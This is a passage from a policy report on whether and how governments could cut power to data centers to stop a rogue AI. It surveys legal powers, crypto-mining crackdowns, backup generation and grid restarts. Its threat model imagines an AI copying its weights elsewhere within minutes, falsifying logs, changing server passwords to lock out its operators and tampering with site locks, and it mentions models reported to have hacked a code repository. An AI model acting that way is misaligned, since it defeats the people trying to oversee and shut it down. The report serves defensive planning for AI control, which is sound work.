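*Internal Procedures for Issuance of a Grid Security Emergency Order* (2018), in the Code of Federal Regulations, sets out DOE's procedure. After the president's finding, a council of DOE officials under the deputy secretary meets, assigns task groups and sends recommendations to the secretary. Officials try to consult the electricity industry, NERC, federal and state agencies, and the Canadian and Mexican governments. The secretary can replace all of this with a quicker procedure. A company that thinks an order is unclear or technically unworkable can ask for clarification, but the secretary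 alone decides whether to suspend the order in the meantime.

### What states can order

State utility commissions approve the terms of electric service, including the grounds for disconnection. Those terms commonly let a utility cut off a customer without notice if the customer's equipment endangers people or the grid, but a data center running a rogue AI may have no electrical fault. A commission could add a rule to cover that case, much as California's commission wrote rules for wildfire shutoffs. The hearings would take months, so the commission would have to add the rule before an emergency.

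Governors can move faster. California's Emergency Services Act, for example, lists cyberterrorism among the conditions that can justify a state of emergency, alongside fires, floods and severe energy shortages. The governor can then suspend some state rules, direct state agencies and commandeer private property, for which the state must pay reasonable value. Nobody wrote these powers for a deliberate blackout, but they would be easier to stretch to cover an AI emergency than section 202(c), because they are not confined to shortages of electricity. Their main weakness is that a governor cannot order a cut in another state, and PJM's territory covers 13 states and Washington, D.C.

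Texas Senate Bill 6, which became law in June 2025, sets rules for sites with a demand of 75 MW or more. Most such sites that connect after the end of 2025 must have equipment that lets the utility cut their load when ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, orders load-shedding. In an energy emergency, ERCOT can also have large customers reduce their use or switch to their own backup generators, though an AI at a site that switched to generators would keep running. Texas can make such rules largely by itself because its grid is mostly outside the control of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees interstate transmission and wholesale power.

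For stopping an AI, the Texan equipment matters more than the legal power that comes with it. A utility there may be able to switch off one data center remotely while its neighbors keep their power, but the law provides for this only when electricity is short. Covering AI emergencies would require an amendment, and a state without the equipment would also have to get it installed.

#### FERC's decisions on PJM

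PJM tried to get similar control over large customers and won only part of it. It expects their demand to grow by about 70 GW by 2038, according to the National Law Review's *PJM’s Proposal to FERC Targets Data Centers and Other Large Load Customers* (2026). In July 2026 its board decided to ask for a compulsory registry of large customers. The board also wanted a special service for new customers that did not bring enough generating capacity. These customers could connect, but PJM could have their supply reduced in the run-up to a grid emergency. The board planned to pay customers for such reductions.

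FERC approved the registry on October 9, 2026. Utilities must report each site of 50 MW or more, including its location, its power supply and how fast its demand will grow. FERC rejected the curtailment plan, partly because it would "intrude on state jurisdiction over retail rates", as T&D World's *Largest US Grid Operator PJM Triggers ‘Maximum Gen Alert’* reported. FERC also thought the plan appeared to discriminate against large customers.

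The grid operator PJM cannot single out data centers to lose power before homes, hospitals or schools, according to Fox 32 Chicago's *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers*. David Rosner, a FERC commissioner, said that data centers without critical functions should lose power first in an emergency, but that state regulators have to make that rule. If FERC will not let a grid operator choose which customers to cut during a real shortage, it is unlikely to find that the operator already has authority to cut off customers because of the software they run.

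Investigators could still use the registry to see which large sites are in an area and which utility serves each one. It would be less help in finding the AI, because the details T&D World lists do not include whose software runs at a site, and a colocation building may have dozens of tenants.

FERC has given customers more ways to agree to limits in advance. *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load, Behind-the-Meter Generation* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the commission largely upheld new kinds of transmission service for data centers and factories that share a site with a power plant and agree to limit what they draw from the grid under certain conditions. A contract might list an AI emergency among those conditions, which would avoid much of the argument over emergency powers because the customer would already have consented. But a data center beside a power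 plant could stop drawing from the grid, as the contract required, and keep running on the plant's power.

### Orders to the AI company instead of the utility

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export-control law to shut down Anthropic's most advanced models without cutting off their electricity. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarizes law professor Alan Rozenshtein's article about the shutdown. He argued that the government has enormous power to treat such models as national-security assets, but no coherent legal standard for using it.

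Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, 2026, shortly after OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked a major code repository. Lieu wants the government to have "clear authority and process to shut down rogue AI models" (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue*, 2026). The bill would settle who can order a shutdown, which the Commerce Department's improvised use of export controls left unsettled.

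Carrying out the order is harder than giving it. *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), a Washington Examiner opinion piece against the bill, opens with an AI that has changed the passwords on its own servers and locked out the people trying to stop it. Colgan and colleagues think current proposals in general focus on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how anyone would do it.

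If the companies refuse to act, Colgan and colleagues think the realistic route to a shutdown is a court order. A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, sometimes within hours of the request, and the order can last up to 14 days. In April 2011 the Justice Department obtained one against the operators of Coreflood, a network of hijacked computers, and replaced the network's control servers with its own, which sent the malicious program a command to stop. In an AI case, prosecutors would need a legal claim against somebody and evidence to support it, which could be hard to get in the Brown scenario because the agent has been falsifying the logs.

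### Britain and the European Union

The Energy Act 1976 expressly allows the British government to regulate or prohibit the supply and use of electricity. The government used similar powers under an earlier law to impose the three-day week of early 1974, when a miners' dispute had run down coal stocks and most businesses could use electricity on only three days a week. In a domestic emergency, however, the 1976 act requires a threat to fuel or electricity supplies. The Electricity Act 1989 also lets a minister direct an electricity company to do, or not to do, a particular thing, but the only civil emergencies it covers are those likely to disrupt the electricity supply.

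The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 has no such restriction, which makes it the most likely basis for a British cut. The act defines an emergency as an event that threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment, or a war or terrorist attack that threatens serious damage to national security. Ministers must first be satisfied that the need is urgent and that existing law may be too slow or ineffective. The monarch then makes emergency regulations on their advice, or a senior minister makes them if involving the monarch would cause serious delay. The regulations can do almost anything an act of Parliament could do.

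The regulations must also be proportionate to the emergency, which would be hard to show for a regional blackout. The act counts the loss of energy, water, communications, transport and health services as damage to human welfare, and a regional blackout would cause all five. Ministers would need reason to believe that the AI was about to do something worse. No government used these powers in the act's first two decades, even during the Covid-19 pandemic.

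Under European Union law, the first decision to cut power falls to grid operators. A 2017 regulation lets each national operator cut demand to stop a grid emergency from spreading or getting worse. The operator must have a defense plan that includes automatic relays, a procedure for disconnecting customers by hand, and a list of high-priority users with the terms for disconnecting them. A second regulation, from 2019, requires governments to plan for electricity crises, which it defines as significant shortages or an inability to supply customers. A healthy grid powering a dangerous AI would meet neither regulation's conditions, so a government would have to rely on its own national-security or civil-protection law.

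### Speed, review and compensation

The legal steps can be quick under most of these powers, if officials accept that the power applies.

| Power | Who orders | Who must obey | Speed and duration | Review | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 202(c) | Energy secretary | Utilities, grid operators, plant owners | At once; 90 days at a time if it conflicts with environmental law | DOE rehearing, then a federal appeals court | The companies agree terms, or FERC sets them |
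| Section 215A | Energy secretary, after a written finding by the president | NERC, its regional bodies, and owners, operators and users of the high-voltage grid | At once if urgent; 15 days at a time, with a new finding for each renewal | DOE rehearing, then a federal appeals court | FERC arranges recovery of substantial, prudent costs |
| California emergency powers | Governor | State agencies, and owners of property the state takes over | Same day; until the governor or legislature ends the emergency | State courts, legislature | The state, for property it uses |
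| Texas Senate Bill 6 | ERCOT, through the local utility | Most sites of 75 MW or more that connect after 2025 | Minutes, during load-shedding | State utility commission | ERCOT, for reductions that customers sell in advance |
| Civil Contingencies Act | Monarch on ministers' advice, or a senior minister | Anyone the regulations cover | Probably hours; up to 30 days | Both houses of Parliament must approve within seven days of receiving the regulations; courts | Regulations may provide compensation or none |
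| EU grid-emergency rules | National grid operator | Local network companies and large users | Minutes, until the grid is stable | National regulator | Depends on national law |

A full court review would probably come too late to prevent a blackout, and a three-day blackout ordered by a president could end before a court ruled against it. The D.C. Circuit ruled on the 90-day Campbell order 476 days after DOE issued it. Judges can suspend an order sooner, as they did in 1952, when President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. Truman ordered the seizure in April, and the Supreme Court ruled in June that he had no authority for it.

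The American rules on costs deal with companies that supply power. Neither section 202(c) nor section 215A provides any payment to a household or business that loses its supply. A long order can be expensive even when nobody loses electricity. The Vanguard USA's *DOE Orders Campbell Coal Plant Kept Available Into 2027* reported that Consumers Energy put the net cost of keeping the Campbell coal plant open at $259 million through June 2026, which is about $650,000 a day. *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant* (Walton, 2026) reported that the company had spent more than $300 million by November. Electricity customers bear most of such costs through their bills.

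The same two sections give utilities only partial protection from lawsuits. A company that obeys a section 202(c) order is safe from penalties under environmental law, even if a court later strikes the order down. Section 215A adds protection against penalties under the Federal Power Act itself, including NERC's reliability standards, unless the company is grossly negligent. Neither clearly covers a claim by the family of someone whose ventilator stopped. Utilities' terms of service often limit claims over outages, but a utility's lawyers might not want to rely on them for a deliberate blackout, and could reasonably advise asking DOE for clarification before opening any breakers. That delay would give the AI more time to move.

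Customers could also sue the government for compensation, arguing that it had taken their property for public use. A Second World War case would count against them. In December 1941 the US Army destroyed oil companies' terminals in Manila to keep them from the advancing Japanese, and in 1952 the Supreme Court held that the government owed the owners nothing for the terminals. Customers could answer that the army was at war and the terminals were about to fall into enemy hands, whereas most homes and businesses in a blacked-out region would have no connection with the AI.

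## Governments that cut power to cryptocurrency miners

China, Kazakhstan and Iran have each cut electricity to cryptocurrency miners while leaving nearby customers connected. Miners are computers that earn digital money such as Bitcoin by guessing the answers to mathematical puzzles. A large mine resembles a data center because it is a warehouse full of specialized chips with cooling, cheap power and an internet connection. The three governments mainly wanted to save electricity, and China also wanted to curb financial speculation. They had to find the machines, cut their power and keep them from starting up elsewhere, and a government trying to stop an AI would have to do the same.

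The results are unusually easy to measure, because anyone can estimate the Bitcoin network's total computing speed from public records. This speed, called the hash rate, is the number of guesses that all the miners together make each second. Analysts give it in exahashes per second (EH/s), where one exahash is a billion billion guesses, and calculate it as

hash rate = puzzles solved × average guesses needed per puzzle / time taken.

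The software adjusts the difficulty so that miners solve about 144 puzzles a day. Chance typically moves that number up or down by about 12 (the square root of 144), so a hash rate estimated from a single day can easily be 8 percent off.

### China's provincial orders in 2021

The consultancy Rystad estimated that Bitcoin mining used about 1.1 percent of China's electricity in 2020 (Fortune, 2021). That would be an average load of around 9 GW, nearly as much as that of the 10 GW example region described earlier. The estimate is probably too high, but even half of it would be a very large load to disconnect.

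Inner Mongolia issued a notice on March 9, 2021, to close its existing cryptocurrency mines by April, according to China Daily's *Inner Mongolia shutters cryptocurrency mining operations* (2021). Xinjiang, then the largest mining region, issued an order on June 9 that reportedly shut down mines drawing 1.9 GW, according to The Block's *Chinese bitcoin mining pools see further hash rate plunge on Sichuan shutdown*. Qinghai closed its mines the same day, and Yunnan set a deadline of the end of June.

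On Friday, June 18, 2021, Sichuan's planning commission and energy bureau ordered cryptocurrency mining to stop. Many miners had expected the province to spare them, because in the rainy season it has more hydropower than it can use. Ye and Feng described the notice, which their newspaper had verified, in *China's cryptocurrency crackdown intensifies as Sichuan province orders a stop to mining*. State Grid, the state-owned utility, had to close down 26 named companies by Sunday, while the planning commission tracked electricity use and reported daily. Electricity suppliers had to investigate their other customers, immediately cut off any miners they found, and report the results by June 25. The power went off in the early hours of Sunday, according to China Daily's *Sichuan targets virtual currency mining* (2021).

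Sichuan could move this fast because it already had a list of miners. The Block's *Sichuan orders state power grid to cut supply for 26 bitcoin mining* reported that most of the 26 companies had registered with the government and paid extra to operate in special industrial zones, which the province had created to use up its surplus hydropower. So the companies that had followed the rules lost power first. Many other mines bypassed State Grid by buying electricity privately from small power plants, and The Block expected the order to be less effective against them. Caixin's *Sichuan to Shutter Crypto Mining in Sweeping Crackdown* (2021) reported that the city of Ya'an promised to get rid of mining within a year, far longer than the weekend the registered companies got.

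The miners had some warning, because a national committee on financial stability had announced the crackdown in May. By the time Sichuan acted, one company had announced a move to Kazakhstan and another was leaving for Europe and North America. Others were late, including a Sichuan industry insider who was still looking for somewhere abroad to put the machines on the day of the deadline. "The exit window is closing," the insider told the Global Times (*China to shut down over 90% of its Bitcoin mining capacity*, 2021).

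### How much computing stopped, and where it went

The hash rate averaged 127 EH/s in the week before the Sichuan order, and The Block put it at about 111 EH/s the day after. It fell to its low of 57 EH/s on June 27, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022). Chance probably explains part of that low, since daily figures are noisy and this was the lowest of many. Rauchs (2021), in *Geographic shift*, put the June drop at 38 percent. This roughly matched China's share of world mining just before the crackdown, so he concluded that Chinese miners had stopped at about the same time.

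The Bitcoin network kept running without them. Puzzles took longer to solve until the software, which normally adjusts their difficulty about every two weeks, made them easier. The hash rate then rose by 20 percent over July and August. If Rauchs measured that rise from the lower level, it brought the network from 62 percent to about 74 percent of its earlier hash rate, recovering about a third of the loss. By December 21 the hash rate was 194 EH/s, almost back to its level before the ban, and in February 2022 it set a record of 248 EH/s.

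The Cambridge researchers also estimate each country's share of the total:

| Country | April 2021 | August 2021 | January 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 46% | 0% | 21% |
| United States | 17% | 35% | 38% |
| Kazakhstan | 8% | 18% | 13% |
| Russia | 7% | 11% | 5% |
| Iran | 5% | 3% | 0.1% |

The American hash rate grew from 26 EH/s in June 2021 to 71 EH/s in January 2022. Some of that growth came from new machines, and we can't tell from the hash rate how much came from machines shipped out of China. But Chinese operators were used to moving their machines. Rauchs (2021), in *New data reveals timeline of China’s bitcoin mining exodus*, found that they took them to Sichuan every rainy season for the cheap hydropower. During the 2020 season, Sichuan's share of Chinese mining rose from 15 to 61 percent while Xinjiang's fell from 55 to 10 percent.

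### The miners who stayed in China

The table's figure of zero for China is probably wrong. The Cambridge researchers get their location data from mining pools, groups of miners who combine their computing and share the earnings. The data shows where a miner's internet connection appears to come from, which a miner can disguise with a virtual private network (VPN). China's reported share jumped from zero in August 2021 to 22 percent in September. The researchers doubted that anyone could have found or built that much hidden capacity in a month, and thought it more likely that many miners had kept mining in secret, using foreign connections until they felt safer.

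A VPN can't hide a fall in the worldwide hash rate, however, so a great many machines did stop in June. The Cambridge data don't show how many of them restarted in China during the summer and how many went abroad.

Some covert miners used off-grid electricity and small, scattered sites. Others posed as data research or storage facilities, according to Bloomberg's *China warns state firms on crypto mining, mulls punitive steps* (2021). Such disguises are hard to detect from outside because an electricity meter shows how much power a building uses, but not what its computers are doing. The government therefore put pressure on the people who would know. A national notice in September 2021 made the ban on new mines a test of local governments' performance (Xinhua, *China to tighten clampdown on virtual currency mining*, 2021). In November, the national planning agency said it was considering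 punitive prices for people who mined on cheap household electricity (Ouyang, *More crackdowns aimed at currency mining underway*, 2021). The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *关于签署不参与虚拟货币“挖矿”行为信用承诺书的通知* (2022) told data center operators to check their own sites and their customers' activities, and to sign a pledge not to take part in mining. Those who broke the pledge faced higher electricity prices and a mark on their public credit record.

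Four years after the ban, China still had about 145 EH/s of mining capacity, or 14 percent of the world total, according to Hashrate Index's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2025). That is more than the whole world had just before Sichuan's order, though newer machines make far more guesses with the same electricity. Industry sources cited in TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin's Shadow Hash in Xinjiang, China* (2025) said distributors were shipping machines to Xinjiang, one of the first regions to close its mines in 2021.

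Inspectors targeted the Xinjiang mines in December 2025, but it was hard to tell how many they had closed. Jack Jianping Kong, who runs a chip company, claimed that the hash rate had dropped by about 100 EH/s and that at least 400,000 machines had gone offline. TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin Network Shrugs off China Crackdown* (2025) checked this against figures from individual pools and found a lasting loss of only about 20 EH/s. The steepest falls, about 200 EH/s in total, were at two pools that mostly serve North America, where a cold snap had led miners to cut their power use that weekend. Some Xinjiang miners may also have switched off for a few days to avoid the inspectors, and in the pool figures this would look like an ordinary dip.

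### Kazakhstan

Kazakhstan attracted many of the miners leaving China, and by late 2021 it was short of electricity. But the first large interruption to its mines in 2022 came on January 5, when, during violent protests over fuel prices, the country's largest telecom company shut down the internet, apparently on the president's orders. About 12 percent of the world's hash rate disappeared within hours, according to Fortune (2022). Miners need a connection to submit their answers, so the shutdown stopped their work even where they still had power.

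Later that month, KEGOC, the state-run grid operator, canceled all planned supply to miners from January 24 to midnight on January 31, in a memo reported by CoinDesk's *Kazakh Crypto Miners Cut Off From Electricity Supply Until End of January* (2022). The memo was dated January 21, so miners had at most three days' notice of this cut. An industry association's president said that KEGOC had already stopped supplying miners on January 17, according to Neftegaz.RU's *Kazakhstan power operator cuts crypto miners off the grid*. As in Sichuan, registered companies were the easiest to reach. Allcom's *Kazakhstan Shuts Down Crypto Mining Farms Till February* gives their number as 69, citing local media.

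The cut did not prevent a blackout. On January 25, a day after the official cutoff for miners, a technical fault left millions of people in Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan without power. Miners denied causing the blackout.

The cut also did not stop all the mining. If every Kazakh miner had been off for the week without internet and again for the eight days without power, January's average hash rate would have been about half its normal level. The Cambridge researchers put it at 24.8 EH/s, only 9 percent below the October peak of 27.3. Unless their data miss short stoppages, many miners probably kept running, and the unregistered ones were best placed to do so. The government later raised taxes on mining and began cracking down on unregistered miners.

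### Iran

Iran banned cryptocurrency mining for nearly four months from late May 2021, hoping to reduce summer blackouts. The energy minister said the authorities had shut down 3,646 illegal mining farms with 196,233 machines by July 7, and that unauthorized farms used 570 MW, according to IranWire's *Industries at Risk as Bitcoin Mining Brings Blackouts to Iranian Cities* (2021). The average farm shut down had 54 machines and, if the 570 MW refers to the same farms, drew about 160 kilowatts, less than a three-hundredth of the 50 MW threshold for PJM's new registry. The largest seizure up to that time was of 7,000 machines in an abandoned factory in Tehran, according to The Daily Star's *Iran seizes 7,000 cryptocurrency computer miners, largest haul to date*. The raids did not save enough power, and the same minister announced that industries would close for two weeks.

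Licensed miners were easier to deal with. When demand reached a record 62,500 MW in another hot summer, Iran's state power company, Tavanir, told all 118 licensed centers to disconnect from the national grid at the start of July, according to FinanceFeeds' *Iran cuts power supply for licensed cryptocurrency miners*.

Iran's hash rate fell from 3.75 EH/s in August 2021, in the middle of the ban, to 0.23 EH/s the following January, according to Cambridge's figures. Miners getting better at hiding may explain part of the drop. In late 2024, Iranian media were still reporting daily police raids on illegal mines, many in apartments and using VPNs, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran is having rolling blackouts. Some electric companies blame bitcoin mining*.

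### From mining machines to AI hardware

These cases are good evidence that a utility can cut off large, known computing sites within days, or faster, without blacking out the people around them. The biggest AI data centers should be at least as easy to find as Sichuan's registered mines, and some are on cryptocurrency mining sites. Bloomberg's *Crypto Rout Squeezes Bitcoin Miners as AI Pivot Gains Urgency* (2025) reports that mining companies have been turning to AI as Bitcoin profits shrink, and Philpot's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2026) describes money moving from mining into AI.

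A cryptocurrency mine is easier to switch off than an AI data center. An hour without power costs a miner little more than an hour's earnings, so most mines don't pay for backup generation, and some American miners sell grid operators the right to cut their power. AI data centers usually have backup power, and their contracts with customers tend to penalize interruptions. Sichuan's miners lost their power even though they had government approval, but an American utility that did the same could expect lawsuits.

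AI hardware is harder to move than mining machines. Each mining machine works on its own and needs only a modest internet connection, so an operator can truck it to any warehouse with enough power and plug it in. Training a large AI model takes thousands of chips, often liquid-cooled, joined by very fast links, and rebuilding such a cluster elsewhere would probably take months.

Anyone could already download Bitcoin's software, so the Chinese miners had to move only their computing capacity. An AI trying to escape a power cut would instead need to move only a file, if it could get access to suitable chips somewhere else. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, or 8,000 gigabits. Copying it over a connection of 10 gigabits per second would take 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes. Many miners had nowhere to go even though China announced its crackdown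 a month ahead, but the same warning would give an AI time to copy itself thousands of times.

It would also be harder to tell whether a power cut had stopped an AI than whether it had stopped mining. The worldwide hash rate fell when Chinese miners switched off and rose again when mining resumed elsewhere. AI has no comparable public measure. A meter could show that one data center had lost power, but investigators would have to search other companies' computers to find out whether the AI was still running.

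## Data centers that keep running when the grid is cut

Unlike most cryptocurrency mines, most data centers have backup power, which takes over so quickly that the computers run without a break.

### Batteries, generators and fuel

When the grid supply fails, an uninterruptible power supply (UPS) immediately takes over powering the data center. NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* describes the main designs. Some data centers have central battery units of 2 to 5 megawatts each, while others put a small unit of 3 to 4 kilowatts in every rack of computers. A rotary UPS instead uses a heavy flywheel to keep a generator turning while a diesel engine starts.

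The batteries need to last only until the backup generators are running, so operators typically install enough for a few minutes. The generators then power the computers and the cooling equipment. Without cooling, densely packed AI chips would soon overheat.

After that, the limit is fuel. The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centers, requires at least 12 hours' supply on site, and many operators keep one to three days' worth. A diesel generator burns roughly 270 liters for each megawatt-hour it produces, and a large road tanker carries about 30,000 liters, so a site running at full load would need approximately the following:

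| Site's load | Diesel per day | Tankers per day |
|---|---|---|
| 50 MW | 0.3 million liters | 11 |
| 300 MW | 1.9 million liters | 65 |
| 1,000 MW | 6.5 million liters | 216 |

A 300 MW site would need a tanker of fuel every 22 minutes. A small site could probably run on deliveries for weeks, but a very large one would struggle once its tanks ran low. A 300 MW site with enough fuel for two days at full load could make it last about 20 days by switching off most of its chips and cutting its load to 30 MW. That might be plenty for an escaped AI that only had to keep running.

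Some large AI sites have less protection. Microsoft has said that its Fairwater site in Atlanta has no generators or UPS units for its AI chips, because the local grid is reliable and leaving them out saves money. A grid cut would stop those chips almost immediately.

### Sites with their own power plants

Other AI sites would barely be affected by a grid cut. Elon Musk's company xAI used gas turbines to get its Colossus data center in Memphis running quickly. Musk has written that Colossus and two other xAI data centers nearby will need nearly 2 GW, according to an article in the AI Incident Database. A site whose own gas plant can carry its whole load can run without the grid for as long as gas arrives.

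The AI Now Institute, a research group, reports that data center companies have looked for their own gas and nuclear power because local grids have struggled to supply them. It wants to prohibit these arrangements, and a ban would also make a grid cut more likely to work. But Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) reported that investors know little about how reliable these sites are, and that more failures could push the industry back toward the grid.

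A gas-powered site may be easier to stop than one with full diesel tanks. It usually stores little or no gas, so closing a pipeline valve would stop the turbines within minutes. But the gas company would have to close the valve, so an order to the electric utility would have no effect.

### Northern Virginia, July 2024

Northern Virginia has more data centers than anywhere else in the world. At about 7 p.m. on July 10, 2024, a surge protector called a lightning arrestor failed on a 230-kilovolt transmission line there and caused a short circuit. Protective equipment disconnected the line within 42 milliseconds.

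Many short circuits clear by themselves, so the equipment at each end of the line automatically switches the line back on. This one was permanent, so each reconnection caused another short circuit. There were six in 82 seconds, and the longest lasted 66 milliseconds. Each time, the voltage in the area fell to between 25 and 40 percent of normal.

A battery UPS normally returns the load to the grid as soon as the voltage recovers. But at some data centers, repeated disturbances, typically three within a minute, switch the site to backup power until someone reconnects it by hand. When the third dip came, 16 seconds after the first, about 1,260 MW left the grid and did not return for hours. In all, about 1,500 MW of data center load left the grid, and utility equipment had not disconnected any of it.

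The grid's frequency rose to 60.047 Hz, less than a tenth of a percent above normal, and returned to 60 Hz in about four minutes. The eastern grid has so many spinning generators that losing 1,500 MW of load hardly speeds them up. Voltage also rose, to 7 percent above normal, because less power was flowing through the local lines. Operators lowered it by disconnecting capacitor banks, which raise voltage.

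Data Center Dynamics' *Virginia narrowly avoided power cuts* counted 60 data centers and described the event as a near miss. NERC, however, found that neither the frequency nor the voltage had reached a dangerous level, though it warned that larger losses could cause more trouble.

### A larger event in 2026

A larger loss came at 7:56 a.m. on July 22, 2026, after a mechanical failure took another 230-kilovolt line in Northern Virginia out of service. According to PJM, data centers drawing 2,970 MW switched to backup power. That raised the voltage, which led another 1,099 MW of load to disconnect. The total load on PJM's grid fell by about 3,800 MW, from 99,984 MW to 96,205 MW. PJM reduced generation and brought the imbalance back within its limit in nine minutes. NERC allows 30 minutes.

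The second wave suggests that suddenly opening the breakers to a single large site could raise the local voltage enough to send neighboring data centers onto their generators. Operators would do better to reduce the site's load in steps, or to adjust the voltage as they disconnect the site.

Colgan and colleagues refer to two recent events in which data centers ran on backup power after their grid connection was severed. They probably mean the July 2024 and July 2026 events, though in both cases the data centers' own controls disconnected them from a grid that was still working. A substation fire in Virginia's Loudoun County in the summer of 2025 fits the description better. Citing the state's environmental regulator, Gottlieb reports in *Data Centers and Outages* that data centers that depended on the substation used backup power for several days. The fire is also better evidence of how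 long sites can last, because a brief switch to backup power shows only that the batteries and generators start properly. Dominion Energy, the local utility, said the data centers in the 2026 event were on backup power "for a very short period of time", as quoted in The Energy News Beat's *Data Center Alley Crisis Averted, But Sends A Huge Warning*.

Large transfers are becoming more common. Power Magazine reports that NERC counted two of more than 1 GW in 2025. One was probably the loss of about 1,500 MW that PJM recorded in the same part of Virginia that February. According to Owens, the founder of an energy-data company, Ireland's grid operators have documented four smaller ones, which grew from 74 MW in January 2022 to 387 MW in May 2025.

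Regulators want data centers to stay connected to the grid through brief disturbances. FERC has ordered NERC to write binding standards for data centers, and PJM expects the requirements for riding through voltage dips to come in 2027. The Irish grid operators have proposed letting a site switch to backup during a dip, provided it generally returns at least 90 percent of its demand to the grid within half a second of the voltage recovering. Such rules would make the grid steadier, but they would not shorten the time a site can run on its own in a blackout.

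### Texas in 2021 and Iberia in 2025

Most large data centers in Texas appear to have kept running on generators during the outages of February 2021, even though icy roads made diesel deliveries uncertain. When the Spanish and Portuguese grids collapsed on April 28, 2025, data center operators there also reported that generators had kept their sites online. The Iberian blackout was a fairly easy test of backup power, because most of the peninsula had electricity again within a day and many sites would have had enough fuel to last that long without a delivery.

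Many of the people who used those data centers lost power at their homes, offices and phone masts. If power were cut to stop an AI, the public and some of the investigators could lose their connections while the AI stayed online. The main fiber routes between data centers generally have backup power too, so the AI might still be able to copy itself to another region.

### Orders that move data centers onto their own generators

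In 2026 the US Department of Energy (DOE) repeatedly let grid operators tell data centers to use their own generators, to free up grid power for everyone else. It did this under section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which lets it deal with electricity shortages. In its *Request for Emergency Order Under Federal Power Act, Section 202(c)* (2026), PJM asked for permission to have data centers run their generators "instead of grid power" so that it could avoid cutting off homes.

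The first orders came with Winter Storm Fern. The Texas order ran from January 24 to 27, the PJM order from January 26 to 31, and the order for Duke Energy in the Carolinas from January 26 to 30. The Department of Energy extended the PJM and Duke orders before a second storm, according to its *Energy Department Extends Emergency Orders in the Carolinas and Mid-Atlantic* (2026).

The Department of Energy (DOE) issued more orders for PJM later in the year. Its *Order No. 202-26-23* (2026) followed a request PJM made in May, and The Energy Mag's *DOE Lets PJM Tap AI Data Center Backup Power During Heat Wave* (2026) described another that ran from June 30 to July 3. DOE issued two more, one on July 14 and one for October 13 to 16, when unusually warm weather coincided with power-plant maintenance. The Southwest Power Pool, which runs the grid across 14 states, was under an order from July 26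 to August 3, according to T&D World's *DOE Issues Emergency Order to Bolster Southwest Power Pool Reliability* (2026).

The Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-06*, the January order for PJM, made the generators a last resort. PJM could call on them just before or during the most serious level of grid emergency, when operators may have to start cutting off ordinary customers. It then had a day to send DOE a list of the generators it had used. The order exempted generators serving a critical need, including those at:

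- defense, homeland security and first-responder sites
- air traffic control centers
- hospitals and 911 call centers
- water and wastewater plants
- natural gas pipelines and gathering facilities.

The Department of Energy estimated in *Energy Secretary Issues Emergency Order to Secure Texas Grid* (2026) that the country had more than 35 GW of unused backup generation. By comparison, PJM was forecasting a peak demand of about 147 GW during the January storm. The orders also covered other large industrial and commercial customers, so not all of the 35 GW is at data centers. Most of it would not directly supply anyone else, because these sites generally power themselves and do not send electricity back to the grid, according to Fortune's *Over a million people are losing power during a freezing snowstorm* (2026).

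The January orders turned out to be a precaution, since the Texas and PJM operators did not ask data centers to start their generators during the storm or immediately after it, according to Bisnow's *US Lets Grids Tap Data Centers for Power*. Some data centers also run generators under voluntary programs that pay large customers to use less grid power. EconDash's *Dark smoke rose above a Virginia data center* reports that diesel generators ran in Ashburn, Virginia, during the July heat wave, and that data centers make up around 5 percent of participants in PJM's programs.

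All these arrangements depend on data centers being able to disconnect from the grid and keep running. The same ability would defeat a grid cut aimed at an AI. It would also make the result hard to check, because the utility's meter would read zero whether the computers had stopped or were running on diesel. Investigators would have to look for other signs, such as generator exhaust, heat from the cooling equipment or network traffic.

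### Fuel deliveries and access to the site

The authorities could stop a site running on diesel by waiting for its fuel to run out. They would have to turn back tankers, since data center operators often have contracts for emergency fuel deliveries. In a regional blackout, hospitals and water plants would need the same diesel and trucks, so officials could not simply halt all deliveries and would need to know where each truck was going.

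Staff can also work around fuel problems. When Hurricane Sandy flooded the fuel pumps of a building in Lower Manhattan in 2012, workers kept a data center there running by carrying diesel up 17 flights of stairs in buckets. Even if a blockade stopped every fuel delivery, the generators could run on what was already in the tanks, and two days' fuel would give the AI far more time than it needed to copy itself elsewhere.

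Going in and switching the machines off is much quicker. A technician would have to open the grid breakers, shut down the generators and disconnect the UPS. Many computer rooms also have an emergency switch, partly for firefighters, that cuts power to everything in the room.

If the operator cooperates, this takes minutes. If not, the police would need legal authority to enter and an electrician who could find the right equipment. They might also have to get past electronic locks that the AI had tampered with. Once inside, they could switch off the machines without cutting power to the neighbors.

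## How a dead grid is restarted

Most power stations need electricity before they can generate any. A coal plant has to run conveyors, fans and water pumps to raise steam, and this equipment can use 5 to 10 percent of the plant's output. A gas turbine needs a motor to spin it up before it can burn fuel. The grid normally supplies this power, so when the whole grid is dead, most plants cannot start themselves. A black start is the process of restarting a grid without outside electricity.

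A well-run regional cut might never require a restart, because operators could disconnect customers but leave the high-voltage lines live and some power stations running. But if they misjudged the voltage or the balance between generation and load, the region's grid could collapse completely, and they would have to restart it from nothing.

### From one generator to a whole region

Operators begin by opening breakers across the dead network, so that power will reach only the equipment they choose. They then start a black-start unit, a generator that can start without power from the grid. Many hydro plants can do this because they need little more than a battery to open their water gates. A diesel engine can start on a battery or compressed air, and a gas turbine can start on power from a small diesel generator beside it.

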